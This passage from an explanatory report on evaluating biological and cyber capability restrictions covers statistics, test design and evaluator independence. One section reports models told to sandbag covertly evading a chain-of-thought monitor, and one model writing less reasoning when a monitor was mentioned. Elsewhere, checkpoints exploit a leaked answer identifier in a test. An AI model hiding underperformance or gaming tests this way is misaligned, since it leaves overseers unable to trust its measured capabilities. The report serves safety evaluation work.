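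Lee and colleagues' main model makes a good worked example. Qwen2.5-14B got 79.2% of about 1,273 hazardous biology questions right before the training and 80.4% afterwards with the token supplied, a total change of +1.2 points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that change would be

√(0.804 × 0.196 / 1,273 + 0.792 × 0.208 / 1,273) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1.9 to +4.3 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. But the data don't exclude a rise of 4 points, or about 51 questions.

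These models would pass as equivalent with a five-point margin but not with a two-point margin, so the choice of margin needs a reason. One way to judge a margin is to compare it with the progress between successive models. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, so a five-point margin on that test would let two models differ by more than those releases do and still count as equivalent.

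The evaluators could get a narrower interval from the same questions. The calculation above treats the two models as if each had answered its own random set, but both answered the same ones, and such closely related models probably agreed on most of them. Let *u* be the number of questions that only the restricted model got right, *v* the number that only the original got right, and *n* the total. The change is (*u* − *v*) / *n*, and its standard error is

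√(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)² / *n*) / *n*.

The published percentages don't determine *u* and *v*. If they were, for example, 58 and 43, the change would still be 1.2 points, but the standard error would fall to 0.8 and the interval would run from about −0.4 to +2.7, which excludes a rise of 4 points. In this hypothetical case, exactly one of the two models would be right on 8% of the questions, compared with about 32% if their answers were independent.

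Pairing requires a record of which questions each model got right. A developer could give an auditor that record without publishing any hazardous questions. Even with pairing, if the two models' results differ on 8% of questions, the test needs about 3,000 questions for the confidence interval to fit within a one-point margin. That figure assumes the observed change is exactly zero, and any other change would require more questions.

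If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, asking each question several times averages out the variation. SecureBio repeats its virology test at least ten times for this reason. Repetition adds little for a model that always picks its most likely next token, as Lee and colleagues' models did, and it never makes up for having too few questions.

Training results also vary, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models. Lee and colleagues trained each model three times with each method. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one restricted model and one control would have a standard error of 2.1 points from that variation alone. Training five of each would reduce it to about 0.9. A single pair may be enough to judge a particular released model, but a claim about a restriction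 method in general needs several. Repeating the last stage of a large model's training five times could be very expensive, so developers might repeat the training on smaller models and make only one full-size comparison.

### Tests that could reveal new knowledge

Narrow intervals are of little use if the questions don't cover what the model might have learned. Published questions are particularly weak evidence because a model may have seen them, or discussions of them, in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects the score is too high. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

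Unpublished material avoids much of this problem. OpenAI built another version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The scientists who wrote TroubleshootingBench for OpenAI had to change several steps of any published laboratory procedure they used. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. To test a restriction, the best unpublished questions would cover the same subjects as the restriction's training material.

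Open-ended questions leave more room to detect a gain in capability than multiple-choice questions do. The original Qwen2.5-14B scored 79.2% on WMDP-Bio with answer options and 42.7% without them, so it could recognise many answers that it didn't produce unaided. If a restriction made the model able to produce those answers, its multiple-choice score might barely change. However, a judge, usually another language model, has to grade free-text answers, and its mistakes add noise.

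Long tasks with tools can reveal gains in planning and troubleshooting that no single question would. On SecureBio's ReproBAIT, where an agent rebuilds published biological AI models, the helpful-only GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the comparison covers only six tasks, so a difference of a few points between a restricted model and its control would be very weak evidence of a change in capability.

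Test tasks can leak their answers. In OpenAI's former protein-binding test, one of five candidates was always a true binder, which the models weren't supposed to know. Some interim checkpoints inferred this from an identifier in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts. If a restricted model noticed such a clue and the control didn't, the restricted model would score higher without being better at biology.

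Trials with people come closest to measuring the practical effect of a change in capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes an uplift study as one in which one group uses an AI model and a control group has only other resources. To test a restriction, researchers could instead randomly assign people to the restricted model with its gate open or to the control model, and have them do a harmless task that needs similar skills. These trials are slow and imprecise. With 50 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups extends about 20 percentage points either way. A trial of that size could detect a large gain but could not establish that the two models are equivalent within a few percentage points.

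### Saturated tests and deliberate underperformance

A benchmark is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. If a model starts at 100%, a restriction can't raise the score even if the model learns something from it, although the test would still show a large loss of capability. Saturated tests are therefore especially poor evidence that a restriction adds no knowledge.

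A test's ceiling can be well below 100%. OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, although Astra scored far below 100% even with refusals counted as correct. Flawed questions or unreliable grading can lower the ceiling. OpenAI added a second check to SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, after finding that the public grader made enough mistakes to limit scores. A test can also be too hard to show a difference between models. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0% on the protein-binding test, which isn't useful evidence that they were equally capable.

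A model may also sandbag, or do badly on purpose. OpenAI tested this ability by telling GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 WMDP questions. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring system then checked the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had sandbagged but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On an internal software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

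The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring did no better, missing almost all of the sandbagging on WMDP by either model, whatever instructions the models were given. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

These results measure the models' ability to hide sandbagging, not their inclination to, because OpenAI told them to hide it. When OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra didn't hide its sandbagging. But in another experiment, in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, just mentioning the monitor made Astra write less reasoning and get caught less often.

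A fall of 16 points is several times larger than the changes evaluators try to detect when they test a restriction. If the restricted model and the control held back equally, most of the effect would cancel out. But refusal training could make the restricted model more likely than the control to hold back on hazardous questions. Evaluators might then report a loss of capability that never happened, or miss a real gain. Retraining on a correct demonstration of the task is a partial defence, since it worked on password-locked models, but a model that holds back strategically may be harder to unlock.

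### Who can run the tests

Anyone with an account can test a model with its restriction on, but outside evaluators depend on the developer for anything more, because only the developer can save the starting checkpoint and train the control. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio commits to disclosing which versions of a model it received, reporting publicly if its access was insufficient, and requesting versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. Such versions are good for measuring underlying capability, but they aren't a substitute for the control, which needs the same training as the restricted model apart from the restriction.

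Outside evaluators also have little time. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before delivering its preliminary findings, and sent its final report four days before the public release. AISI ran out of time to test GPT-6 Astra's monitorability on long tasks with tools. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, which makes sandbagging harder for outsiders to notice. An evaluator could rerun a prepared comparison within a few weeks, but only if the developer had already trained the control model.

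SecureBio bases its practices on *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published in December 2025. As SecureBio applies it, the standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio helped write the standard and included a review against it in its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

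In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's rules on independence are too weak. For example, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if their report is unfavourable. That worry is particularly hard to avoid here, because nobody can test a restriction properly without the developer's cooperation. Evaluators also have to take the developer's word for how it made each version. A developer could make this easier to check by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it, so that an auditor could later confirm that the files had not changed.

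Evaluators who work inside the company could see more of the process, including the training of the control. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to host them. Its conditions include full editorial control for the evaluators, no payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the company. It also recommends that each company host several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

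Official guidance is more general. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for complying with the code, with headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, rigorous testing, independent external assessors and monitoring after release. In the United States, the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* from NIST, the standards agency, is still an outline. It leaves specific methods to an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature.

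The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including UK AISI, issued joint guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous data. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision the test should inform. For a test of a restriction, that decision might be whether to plan for theft of the model as if it had no restriction.

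The closest match to the protocol is in a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies. The report recommends proper elicitation, consistent testing across models, appropriate controls and baselines, and an account of statistical uncertainty. This advice is so general that a developer could follow it without training a control or setting an equivalence margin.

Governments are also paying for tests. SecureBio is part of a group led by FAR.AI that will provide the European Commission with biological evaluations over three years, and SecureBio's work includes measuring how well people do on them. This would give the Commission good tests, but it would still need the right versions of each model.

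### Retesting after updates

An equivalence result applies only to the weights the evaluators tested. If the developer changes only a classifier, evaluators need to retest just the gate. Any further training requires another capability test, even if the model keeps its name. OpenAI warns that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions than the original releases, so a model's name isn't enough to identify which version was tested.

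SecureBio's regular tracking with BioTIER shows how quickly a gate can change after release. The test has three groups of prompts: topics so dangerous that SecureBio thinks models should restrict them, risky topics that should be open to verified researchers, and harmless or borderline biology. Models should refuse the first two for general users and answer the third. These are the largest changes that SecureBio describes:

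| Model | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless and borderline prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% |

The change in Claude Opus 5.5 took place between October 29 and November 5, 2026, while its refusal rate for hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. SecureBio traced the changes in Opus and Grok to blocks outside the model. Gemini's refusals came from the model itself at first, but almost all of the later ones came from a classifier. BioTIER doesn't measure capability, but knowing where a refusal comes from helps testers decide what to retest. A change in the model's own refusals could mean that its weights have changed, while a change in outside blocks gives no reason to think so.

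Small changes can also build up over a series of updates. If each of five updates raised a model's hazardous-capability score by 1.5 points, each new version would be within a two-point margin of the one before it, but the last would score 7.5 points above the original. Developers should keep the original checkpoint and compare each new version with both it and the previous release.
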